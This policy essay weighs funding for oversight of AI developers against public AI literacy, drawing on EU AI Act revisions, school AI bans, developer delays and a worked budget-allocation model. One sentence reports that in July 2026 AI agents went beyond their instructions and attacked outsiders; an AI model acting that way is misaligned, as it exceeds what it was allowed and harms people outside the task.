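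Schools can evidently change access to AI quickly. The filter in Los Angeles was already running when officials told the school board's AI committee about it, which surprised the members. Teaching students about AI takes longer. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* requires only two 45-minute modules on AI, and only in high school. They cover how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate use in school, but fraud isn't among the listed topics.

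Younger pupils can still learn about AI without using it, but they can't practise on a chatbot in class. Such practice was a central part of the French workshop that seemed to make pupils more selective. These pupils can still use a chatbot at home, and Dale reports that Los Angeles can't stop students from using AI on their own devices unless they sign in with a district account. The restrictions therefore remove supervised use more reliably than unsupervised use.

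Critics worry most about poorer children. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), Jean-Claude Brizard says that children of better-off parents will learn to use AI anyway while poor children go without. Brizard runs Digital Promise, the non-profit that received Google's $4m grant for AI training, so he has an interest in keeping AI in schools. But the gap in teacher training makes his concern plausible.

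Supporters expect the bans to change the products. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove problematic features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor, hopes a moratorium will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools. But Victor Lee of Stanford doubts that a complete ban is technically possible, because search engines, translation tools and presentation software now contain generative AI.

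New York's one-year limit fits Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. In April 2027, an advisory coalition will recommend what to do next. The moratorium began in every class up to 8th grade at once. The coalition would have better evidence if the city had instead applied it to a randomly chosen half of its schools and compared them with the rest.

The reversals are a risk for a funder however well a course works. New York is turning off generative AI in roughly 38 classroom tools, and lessons built around those features will need replacing. Countries are also moving in opposite directions. Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026) reports that Norway moved to ban generative AI for students through seventh grade, while the United Arab Emirates now requires AI lessons from kindergarten onwards.

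### Lessons that age and lessons that last

Slow teaching is less of a problem when the lessons stay true. Early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers, and guides to spotting fakes told people to count the fingers. Newer generators rarely make this mistake, so the old advice can now lead someone to trust a fake because its hands look normal. The advice to listen for a robotic voice has become outdated in the same way.

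Checking through a second channel, such as ringing a relative back on a known number, works however realistic the fake is. It fails if the criminal also controls that channel, for example by taking over the relative's phone number, but a better voice clone doesn't make that easier. Advice about which questions not to ask a chatbot will probably go out of date sooner, because as chatbots improve, a list of risky health questions could start to turn people away from good answers.

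The time a lesson stays useful also limits how many people can be up to date. Suppose a country teaches a different 10% of its adults each year. If the lesson stays useful for two years, at most 20% of adults have current knowledge at any time. If it stays useful for eight years, up to 80% do, provided they remember it. The same annual budget can therefore protect up to four times as many people, which is a good reason to spend it on teaching habits and let news reports cover the latest flaws in fakes.

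### Cheaper capabilities and open models

Oversight of developers is also harder to sustain. It works best while only a few companies can build a dangerous capability, and that number grows as costs fall. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took at least $4.6m of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

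Using a capable model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. Some costs have fallen much faster, such as the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, which fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Criminals have other costs that don't fall at the same rate, such as paying people to collect the money, but cheap AI lets them afford to target many more victims.

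Many of the cheap models come from outside the countries that want to regulate them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, capable and easy to customise (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. They also want to build up American open models, so competition with China is part of their case.

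The US government has little power to make a Chinese developer test its models. The chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would restrict deployers but wouldn't stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy.

### The months before a capability spreads

Leading developers usually reach a new capability first, so overseeing them can still provide some protection until others catch up. AISI's tests of two open-weight models suggest that catching up takes about four to seven months for hacking. For voice cloning, others have already caught up. An oversight body effectively has longer if a developer shows it a model before release, and much less time if the model leaks. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request.

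Four to seven months is long enough for a testing body to do useful work, as AISI did with OpenAI in the three months before GPT-5. Software suppliers can use that time to find and fix flaws in their software with a leading model before attackers have one as good. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage developers to give defenders this early access. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer releases a model to gradually larger groups so that people can watch how the first users behave and prepare for wider release.

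The interval is too short to write a curriculum, train teachers and reach most adults. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish coping capacity, the resources a society can use right after a shock, from adaptive capacity, which it builds over years and which includes AI literacy. They suggest measuring the capacity to cope with cyberattacks partly by how well organisations track and respond to incidents and how many install security fixes. Literacy can still help during the interval if people learned the right habits before it began, but not otherwise.

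Once the capability has spread, protection depends mostly on measures such as payment holds, patched software and people who check before they pay.

### Paying for more time

A developer or government can also spend money on delaying a capability, which gives everyone else more time to prepare. A developer that waits may lose sales or fall behind its rivals. A government that relies on a developer's promise to wait may have to pay inspectors to check that the developer is keeping it.

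On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's reply for the AI Futures Project, the forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. That estimate depends on the assumptions in their forecasting model, but a small effect is plausible. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors haven't promised to wait.

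If a hospital needs two months to install a difficult fix, three extra days give it only a twentieth of the time it needs. Six weeks of security and alignment work could make Anthropic's next model safer, so the delay may be worthwhile even if it gives the rest of society almost no time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This directly delays public access to such capabilities, but only until another developer releases a similar model.

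A delay would provide much more time if all the leading developers took part. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and developers of open-weight models might use the delay to catch up, so that they could match the next release sooner. The extra time would also help little unless hospitals, software suppliers and testing bodies had the staff to use it. A funder who wants to provide more time therefore has to pay for preparation as well.

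### Tools that work within days

Governments can prepare some tools in advance and use them quickly when a new danger appears. The table compares several of them. The times are rough and assume the preparation is already done.

| Tool | Preparation it needs | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing power to restrict a model | A law, published criteria and expert staff | Days | Cannot recall open-weight copies |
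| Notice of large training runs | A duty to register them | Months before release | Misses small, efficient models |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report, and staff to check reports | Days to weeks | Usually starts after something has gone wrong |
| Public alert | A trusted sender and a simple action to recommend | Hours to days | People ignore alerts that come too often |
| Warning inside a chatbot | The developer's agreement or a legal duty | Days | Does not reach people whom others target with AI |

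A standing power lets a government act without waiting for a new law each time a model causes concern. The US government could act against Fable 5 within days because export controls already existed. To keep that speed without leaving developers to guess what they must fix, legislators would need to set the criteria and a right of appeal in advance, while leaving technical thresholds to the regulator.

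Incident reports can help a regulator notice a new harm, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in harm is often indirect and harder to trace than smoking's. They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, who may know about a problem before any victim does. They also suggest earlier sources of information, such as reports on how much computing power developers are using. These can show where a new capability is likely to appear before developers finish training the model.

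Public alerts are the fastest tool on the literacy side. The Federal Trade Commission's November 2026 warning about fake family emergencies needed no new law or curriculum. An alert can't teach a difficult skill in a few lines, but it can remind people of a habit they already have, such as hanging up and calling back. Alerts should recommend the same action even when the fraud is new. Separate instructions for every new AI tool would be harder to remember, and people would probably stop reading them.

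## Whether funding one strengthens or weakens the other

Funding AI literacy can affect how much oversight a country ends up with. If politicians use a new AI literacy course as a reason to drop a rule for developers, literacy and oversight are substitutes, meaning more of one leads to less of the other. If people who take the course then demand the rule, the two are complements, and spending on one strengthens the other.

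A public AI literacy course can change the chance that an oversight rule passes, and this side effect can matter more than the course's direct benefit. Suppose a course prevents $10m of harm a year, and a rule that parliament is debating would prevent $100m a year. If the course lowers the rule's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points, its expected harm exceeds its benefit. Raising that chance by 10 points would double the course's expected benefit.

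### Shifting the blame to users

Maitra and colleagues fear that a focus on users will displace regulation, because public attention is limited. They cite studies of climate politics in which talk of personal responsibility often crowded out talk of collective action, and they see signs of the same pattern in debate about AI. For example, reports often give AI's energy use per query, and after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on what politeness to chatbots costs, some people urged users to be less polite. But being less polite gives users no influence over the size of the next model or the source of its data centre's electricity.

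Maitra and colleagues also cite a historical example from Matej Cíbik, who argues that campaigning to abolish slavery worked better than campaigning to free slaves because it directed attention to legislation instead of individual owners. They don't excuse people who misuse AI, but they say literacy isn't enough and want compensation, product recalls and new laws as well. Their evidence comes from other fields, so it makes crowding out plausible for AI but doesn't show that an AI course has ever caused it.

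A psychiatric case raises a related objection. In 2025 a group of doctors described a woman with psychosis linked to her use of a chatbot, and suggested better AI literacy as one way to prevent such cases. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, replied in a letter, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* (Jutla, 2026), that the woman already had extensive experience with language models and a firm understanding of how they work. Jutla blames the product's design and marketing, because developers give chatbots a conversational form that makes people imagine a mind behind the text, and their chief executives describe the models as experts in almost everything.

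The case shows that understanding the technology isn't always enough. But it involves only one patient, so it can't show that literacy never helps, and someone who is becoming psychotic may be less able than most people to use what they know.

Jutla compares chatbots to commercial gambling, where companies steered policy and research towards the behaviour of problem gamblers and away from their own practices. The case report doesn't do this, since, as Jutla acknowledges, it also calls for regulation and safer products. Users can also resist a safer product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained. A public that understood why flattery is harmful might have accepted the change more readily, making it easier for OpenAI to keep.

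### Courses that developers pay for

The gambling comparison fits best where the companies that sell AI also pay for lessons about it, as they do for some American teachers. Interface reports that the UK government has partnerships with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030. In January 2026, it raised the target from 7.5 million. A government website hosts short courses developed by industry, and people who complete them earn a digital badge to show employers. The government keeps some control over the content by assessing the courses against a public benchmark that includes responsible use.

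Interface says that corporate training often puts productivity and the use of tools first, although staff also need to know how AI systems fail, whom they can harm and what the law requires. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia go further in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, arguing that technology companies use courses to present AI as inevitable or purely beneficial and to turn learners into customers. Tania Duarte founded We and AI, which worked with the Scottish Government on a free course, so she also has an interest in who gets the money.

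A developer has good reasons to teach some kinds of caution. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented will blame the chatbot, so the developer gains if customers check the chatbot's answers. It gains much less from teaching people when to do without AI, how to switch to a competitor or how to complain to a regulator. A ministry considering a developer's course could check whether the syllabus covers these topics. If it doesn't, the course may still teach its own topics well, but the ministry would need to pay someone else to teach the missing ones.

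Other organisations can reach large audiences too. More than two million people have enrolled in Elements of AI, a free course that the University of Helsinki helped create. In Germany, AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) advertises a free course on the law alongside an introduction to AI. AI Campus receives federal research money for a project on AI skills at universities. It isn't neutral either, since a legal duty to train staff brings it learners, and it welcomed the EU's decision to keep such a duty.

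It is hard to tell whose courses work best. A 2024 review cited by Interface found that researchers had tested few measures of AI literacy beyond basic validity, and none across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certificates for now, because they could encourage untested courses and box-ticking, a concern that also applies to the British badge.

### Literacy as a source of public pressure

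Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also argue that literacy strengthens oversight. Without basic knowledge, they say, people fall back on science fiction when they discuss AI, and companies with the money to promote a story about it can shape policy. People who understand how AI affects them can question that story, join campaigns and challenge decisions in court. As examples, they cite the British government's decisions to abandon a discriminatory Home Office algorithm and to reverse its use of an algorithm to set school-leaving grades during the Covid-19 pandemic.

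These examples show that public pressure can defeat a bad system, but they are weaker evidence for literacy courses. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia say that the UK had no national literacy programme when they wrote. Pupils could object without knowing how the algorithm worked, because they could see that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Knowledge may matter more when a harm is hidden, as when a chatbot slightly favours one party, though people would still need somebody to measure the bias and publish it.

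Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a media literacy programme that contributed to teenagers' intentions to take part in civic life, and say "we might suppose" that AI literacy would have a similar effect. The supposition is reasonable, but people often don't act on their intentions, and those who do won't necessarily campaign for oversight of AI developers.

Polls can show that people are worried about AI without showing that they understand it. In 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people to choose the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. The most common answers were lost jobs (45%), a loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Anyone can choose an item from a list without knowing how an AI system works. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia add that nobody could choose environmental damage, because it wasn't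 on the list.

They link marketing and lobbying to answers such as the one about losing control. But in July 2026 AI agents did go beyond their instructions and attack outsiders, so people may have been right to worry even if they couldn't have explained why. The attacks are also a reason to look closely at courses from charities and universities, because whoever writes a course decides which risks it takes seriously. A course that dismissed loss of control as science fiction could weaken support for testing models.

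An experiment could directly measure how AI literacy programs affect support for rules. Researchers would randomly assign some people to an AI literacy course and others to a course on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups whether developers should have to submit models for testing. A third group would only hear that the government was funding AI courses. If support fell in that group, the promise of a remedy would be reducing it, regardless of what the courses taught. With about 1,500 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in support from 60% to 55%.

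Following Loewenstein's carbon tax experiments, a fourth group could also be told how little the courses are likely to achieve. If this kept up support for regulation, as similar information did for the carbon tax, a government could fund literacy with less risk of weakening that support by being honest about the courses' limits.

### How the EU loosened both protections

According to Interface, the EU has the only binding AI literacy duty that covers a whole economy. The EU rewrote that duty in 2026. The table shows how the duty changed from the original AI Act to the current law, alongside the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and migration.

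| Stage | AI literacy | Start of the rules for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act (literacy duty from 2 February 2025) | Providers and deployers must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff know enough | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states must encourage providers and deployers to train staff | Six months after standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 |
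| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Companies must help staff improve; public authorities must also support literacy in the wider population | 2 December 2027 |
| Law since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers must support the development of staff literacy, without guaranteeing any level | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission wanted to end companies' legal duty on AI literacy. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, explains that the EU would instead have "encouraged" literacy. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that a single duty for every kind of organisation was ineffective and burdened small firms, but added that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train their staff.

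The change was also the proposal's largest estimated saving. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that it would save businesses €222.75m a year, out of a maximum of €429.5m for all the amendments to the Act. That is nearly five times the EU AI Office's initial budget, so one article of a law can impose costs far larger than an oversight body's budget. The estimate covers administrative costs, so it doesn't measure how much useful teaching companies were providing or what mistakes that teaching prevented. The actual saving will probably be smaller, because the final law kept a duty.

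Telecoms companies supported the Commission's plan, while the consumer organisation BEUC and a European doctors' association opposed it. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the EDPB, a board of the EU's data protection authorities, also wanted to keep the duty. They said any new obligation on governments to promote literacy should complement the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI, not replace them.

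Parliament agreed in March 2026, adopting its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final duty follows Parliament's wording almost exactly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But the new Article 4, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), omits one part of Parliament's position. It requires public authorities to support providers and deployers but gives them no matching duty towards the wider population.

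Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The increase in abstentions doesn't show what members thought about literacy, because they were voting on the whole package.

The old and new duties differ less in practice than it may seem, because the original text already asked companies only for their best efforts. Suppose a hospital shows its staff a ten-minute video about a new chatbot. Under the old text, an inspector could have objected that the staff still didn't know enough to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Now the inspector would have to argue that the video was unsuitable for those staff and that chatbot. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to keep records of their training, since a lack of AI literacy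 can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

Nobody found out how well the stricter version would have worked if inspectors had enforced it. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* assigns enforcement to national market surveillance authorities. According to the blog 9am.works, which quotes the Commission's guidance, these authorities were to start enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, six days after the softer version replaced the original. The Commission had called the original duty ineffective more than eight months before that date.

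The delay to the high-risk rules makes the remaining literacy duty harder to carry out. Those rules require developers to document their systems and be transparent about them. Until December 2027, an employer who wants to teach recruiters where a hiring tool goes wrong may have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to disclose. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the rules start later, on 2 August 2028. The EDPB had asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, including transparency. The law also postponed the training duties that the Commission had offered as reassurance.

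The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. More money for the people preparing them might have protected the rules and the training that depends on those rules.

Legislators weakened both protections to reduce costs for companies, rather than strengthening one to make up for weakening the other. But the law also tightened some rules for developers. It gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies and fine them, and it banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban by failing to build reasonable safeguards, even if it never intended its system for that use. Agence Europe links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. As with the school grades, a visible harm seems to have led to action without a literacy programme.

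### Measures that do both

A funder can avoid part of the conflict by choosing measures that both regulate developers and inform users, such as a warning inside the chatbot. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political opinions, but only the developer can show such a warning to every user just before a conversation. Developers have little reason to make it prominent if it leads people to use the product less. A regulator could require the warning, pay independent researchers to test its wording on real users, and replace the wording when people stop noticing it.

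Such a warning could still shift blame, as Maitra and colleagues say of the small notice under ChatGPT's answers. Legislators could reduce this risk by barring developers from using the warning as a defence if the product itself was unsafe. The regulator would also need to test whether the warning makes people reject accurate answers, because a developer could otherwise comply with a warning so broad that it made the chatbot less useful without making anyone safer.

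Required disclosures are another such measure. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains which of the AI Act's disclosure duties the EU delayed. Developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark the images, sound, video and text those systems generate. The EU didn't delay the duties that apply when AI systems interact directly with people or when someone uses AI to make deepfakes.

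The required marks are meant for software to read, so they help the public only if phones, websites or news organisations check for them and display the result. People also need to know what the result means. A mark is good evidence that AI made a recording, but its absence does little to show that the recording is real, since a criminal can use a tool that doesn't add one. If people learned only to look for the mark, they might trust an unmarked voice clone more than they would have without the rule.

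Disclosure could also make lessons more precise. A teacher can tell people to check a chatbot's medical answers, but that advice covers thousands of questions. If developers had to publish independently measured error rates for common types of question, the teacher could say, for example, that the chatbot is reliable on what a blood test measures but often wrong about children's doses. People could then focus on checking the answers most likely to hurt them. The figures would need updating with each new model, which is easier on a website or in a chatbot message than in a printed textbook.

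A levy on developers could pay for teaching that they don't control. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary contributions to research, prevention and treatment with a similar compulsory levy. A levy of 0.1% on an AI developer with $20bn in annual revenue would raise $20m a year, more than twice the total cost of Canada's literacy initiative. An independent board could spend the money on the topics that companies have least reason to cover, and no company could withdraw its share because it disliked a lesson.

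The levy wouldn't make any product safer if every developer paid the same rate. A lower rate for developers that do well in independent tests would give them a reason to improve, but also to lobby the testers. Companies might present the payment as proof that they had dealt with the harm, so the law would have to leave their other duties and fines unchanged. A levy on revenue would raise little from a developer that gives its models away, even if criminals use them for fraud, and other developers or taxpayers would have to pay for teaching people about that fraud.

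## How to work out a division of the money

A funder with one budget for oversight and literacy should move money towards whichever side would prevent more harm with the next pound, until the next pound would prevent the same amount on either side. If the last £1m spent on testing models prevents £3m of harm and another £1m for lessons would prevent £5m, moving £1m from tests to lessons prevents £2m more harm. Each further move gains less, because the lessons go to people who are harder to reach and the funder has to cut more valuable tests. If one side would still prevent more harm with the next pound after receiving the whole budget, it should keep the whole budget.

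This rule compares returns, so showing that a measure does some good isn't enough. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that societies probably underinvest in AI safety and that more prevention would still be worthwhile. That may be true, but preparing people for failures of prevention could bring a higher return.

To apply the rule, a funder needs to know how much harm each extra unit of money prevents, and neither the literacy trials nor the testers' reports provide this. But a small model with invented numbers can show which facts matter most.

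### A model with two harms

The funder has 10 units of money. It spends x on oversight, which here includes alignment research, and y on literacy, so x + y = 10. Each harm has a size H, the loss it would cause if nobody spent anything. The remaining loss is the sum over all harms of

H · exp(−a·x) · exp(−b·y)

The numbers a and b measure how well each kind of spending works against that harm. Because the formula uses the exponential function, exp, each unit of a given kind of spending removes the same share of the remaining loss. A unit of oversight removes about 9.5% when a is 0.1, and a unit of literacy removes about 26% when b is 0.3.

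Harms 1 and 2 both have H = 100 and a = 0.1. Harm 1 is something like cloned-voice fraud, which users can help to prevent, and has b = 0.3. Harm 2 is something like a biological attack, which users cannot affect, so b = 0. Without any spending, the total loss would be 200.

| Oversight (x) | Literacy (y) | Loss from Harm 1 | Loss from Harm 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 73.6 |
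| 7.7 | 2.3 | 23.2 | 46.3 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.5 | 60.7 | 74.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 105.0 |

The best division gives 7.7 units to oversight and 2.3 to literacy. Literacy initially prevents harm at a rate of 30 per unit and oversight at a rate of 20, so a funder with only two units should spend both on literacy. After 2.3 units, literacy has halved Harm 1 and the two rates are equal. Oversight then gets all the remaining money. Because oversight shrinks both harms by the same proportion, the two rates stay equal as they fall, and literacy would still get 2.3 units if the budget were 20.

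The best amount for literacy stays between 2.2 and 2.8 units for any b from 0.3 to 1.0. More effective lessons hardly change it because they soon leave little of Harm 1 for further spending to prevent. If b is 0.2 or less, literacy should get nothing.

The size of Harm 2 matters much more.

| Size of Harm 2 | Best amount for oversight | Best amount for literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 10 |
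| 25 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 200 or more | 10 | 0 |

Each doubling of Harm 2 moves 2.3 units to oversight until the budget runs out. Two funders who agree about every literacy trial could therefore still recommend opposite budgets if one thinks a catastrophe is 20 times as likely as the other does.

In the model, x is everybody's spending on oversight, not just this funder's. If others provide 5 of the 10 units and spend them all on oversight, a funder with the other 5 should give 2.3 to literacy and 2.7 to oversight. If others already spend 8 units on oversight, the funder should put its 2 units into literacy. This matters because developers pay for some safety work themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers have little incentive to pay for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, and that resilience remains underfunded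 relative to the possible damage. But resilience includes far more than literacy, so the gap may be mostly in areas such as hospital security.

### Harm that money cannot remove

Economists have used the same kind of formula for AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates how much a country should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In the formula, spending reduces part of the risk exponentially and leaves the rest unchanged. In his main case, Jones assumes a one-time risk of 1% over ten years and that spending could remove half of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%.

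Adding this feature to the two-harm model also changes the division. If half of Harm 2 would remain no matter how much oversight there was, the best x would fall from 7.7 to 5.4, just as it would if Harm 2 were half the size. A catastrophe therefore justifies spending on oversight only to the extent that oversight can prevent it. Someone who argues for more testing because the danger is enormous also has to show that the tests would reduce it.

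Jones also finds that more effective spending doesn't always call for more money. The best budget is 7.2% of GDP if spending a whole year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The budget falls at the high end because, as with very effective lessons, less risk is left to remove.

His percentages depend on his assumptions, and he tested many others in 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. He treats all spending on AI risk as one fund, so his results don't show how to divide it.

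### When one side may not work at all

The best division depends on a and b, and a funder could be badly wrong about either. For example, oversight would fail completely (a = 0) if all the dangerous models came from developers the regulator had no power over, and literacy would do the same (b = 0) if people forgot every lesson before they needed it.

A funder can compare divisions by their regret, which is the loss a division leaves minus the smallest possible loss in the same case. If oversight fails, the smallest possible loss is 105, which results from spending everything on literacy. Spending everything on oversight would leave a loss of 200, so its regret is 95.

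| Oversight (x) | Regret if both work | Regret if oversight fails | Regret if literacy fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 7.7 | 0 | 45 | 19 | 45 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 48 | 48 |
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 126 | 126 |

No division can bring the largest regret below about 30, and x = 6.5 comes very close to that minimum. It is a robust allocation, meaning it does tolerably well in every case considered. Moving from x = 7.7 to x = 6.5 adds only 1 to the loss if both sides work, but cuts the largest regret by about a third.

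Choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest is called the minimax-regret criterion. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends considering it when decision-makers have no credible way to assign probabilities. He distinguishes it from the maximin criterion, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. In this model, maximin leads to an almost even split, which keeps the worst loss to about 122, the lowest possible. But if the funder adds a case in which both sides fail, every division has a worst loss of 200, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one. Minimax regret still gives 6.5, because every division has zero regret in that case.

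Manski gives a formula for a simpler problem, in which each unit of money does as much good as the one before. Suppose £1m of tests prevents between £2m and £10m of harm, and £1m of lessons prevents between £1m and £5m. For each £1m spent, giving everything to tests could prevent £3m less harm than lessons would have (5 − 2), and giving everything to lessons could prevent £9m less than tests would have (10 − 1). Under minimax regret, lessons get 3/(3 + 9), or a quarter of the money, which limits the possible regret to £2.25m per £1m spent. Under maximin, tests get everything, because their worst result is better. Splitting the money guarantees that some of it goes to the worse option, but rules out a very large mistake.

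A funder willing to assign probabilities can minimise the average loss instead. If oversight and literacy each have a 10% chance of failing, but never fail together, the best x is 7.3. If each has a one-in-three chance, the best x is 6.8. So fairly different estimates of the chance of failure lead to similar budgets.

The funder's choice of which cases to take seriously matters much more. Minimax regret would give oversight 9.6 units if the funder left out the case in which oversight fails, but only 3.7 if the funder left out the case in which literacy fails. An advocate for either side could therefore shift several units by persuading the funder that their own side cannot fail. Manski says that the list of cases should rest on data and plausible theory, but for AI the list will often be open to dispute.

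The criterion also has a logical weakness. As *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Minimax regret can even rank y above x, z above y and x above z when a funder compares the three options two at a time. This happens because regret depends on the best available option, so a new option can raise the regret of some choices more than others. A funder should settle its list of options before calculating anything, and then check whether dropping one of them changes the result.

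### What the model leaves out

Oversight may need a minimum budget to be useful. A testing body with two experts and no computers, for example, achieves almost nothing. Suppose the first 3 units of oversight spending only set up an agency and provide no protection. A funder with a total budget below about 8.6 units should then spend everything on literacy. Just above that level, its oversight spending should jump from zero to about 6.3 units. A small foundation in this position would do better to add to an existing agency's budget than to start its own.

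**Shared causes of failure.** The formula multiplies the two effects, which is reasonable only if the two protections don't fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much this matters. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

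A comparison of seven alignment techniques tentatively concluded that many could fail for the same reasons, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to accept worse performance in return for safety. It also concluded that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the safeguards already in place. For example, suppose that a company's existing safeguard fails in 10% of attacks. A second safeguard that independently fails in 10% of attacks would cut successful attacks to 1%. A second safeguard that fails in only 5% of attacks, all of which also defeat the first, would cut them only to 5%.

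Literacy can still protect people when a developer's safeguards fail, which is a reason to spend some of the money outside the developers' laboratories. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards and uses it to imitate a child's voice, for example, a parent can still ask for the family password. But some problems could weaken both oversight and literacy. A government that wants to please the AI industry might weaken its regulator and also let the industry write the public's lessons about AI.

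**Delay.** The model treats all protection as immediate. If half of literacy's effect came too late to prevent any harm, b would in effect fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the best amount for literacy would be zero. If instead half of oversight's effect came too late, the best amount for literacy would be 5.4 units, more than half the budget. Delay also affects when to spend. In Gan's model of a developer's computing power, a simple rule that concentrates safety research early comes within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested.

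**Effects of one budget on the other.** If literacy campaigns make politicians less interested in regulation, each unit of literacy also weakens oversight. If it lowers a by 5% of its original value, the best division gives all the money to oversight. If literacy instead creates public demand for regulation and raises a by 5% per unit, the best amount for literacy rises from 2.3 to 3.2. An effect that would be hard to detect in a survey can therefore determine whether literacy should get any money.

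Developers may also respond to oversight in ways that reduce its benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories racing to be first with advanced AI. In the model, they race faster when safety work becomes more productive, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. If a similar response lowered *a* from 0.1 to 0.07 in the two-harm model, the best amount for oversight would fall from 7.7 to 6.0. The size of the effect is uncertain because the racing model assumes that laboratories gain nothing from serving customers, but a regulator that controls only part of what developers do should expect some loss of this kind.

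### The climate comparison

Climate economists have worked for decades on a similar division, between mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (such as building sea walls). Mitigation corresponds to oversight, and adaptation corresponds to literacy and other ways of limiting harm later. *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) calculates the best mix with a model of the world economy and climate. It varies the amount of damage and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one.

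| Assumptions | Damage avoided by mitigation | Damage avoided by adaptation | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low damage, high discount rate | 10% | 34% | 44% |
| Low damage, low discount rate | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| High damage, high discount rate | 9.1% | 53% | 62% |
| High damage, low discount rate | 43% | 30% | 73% |

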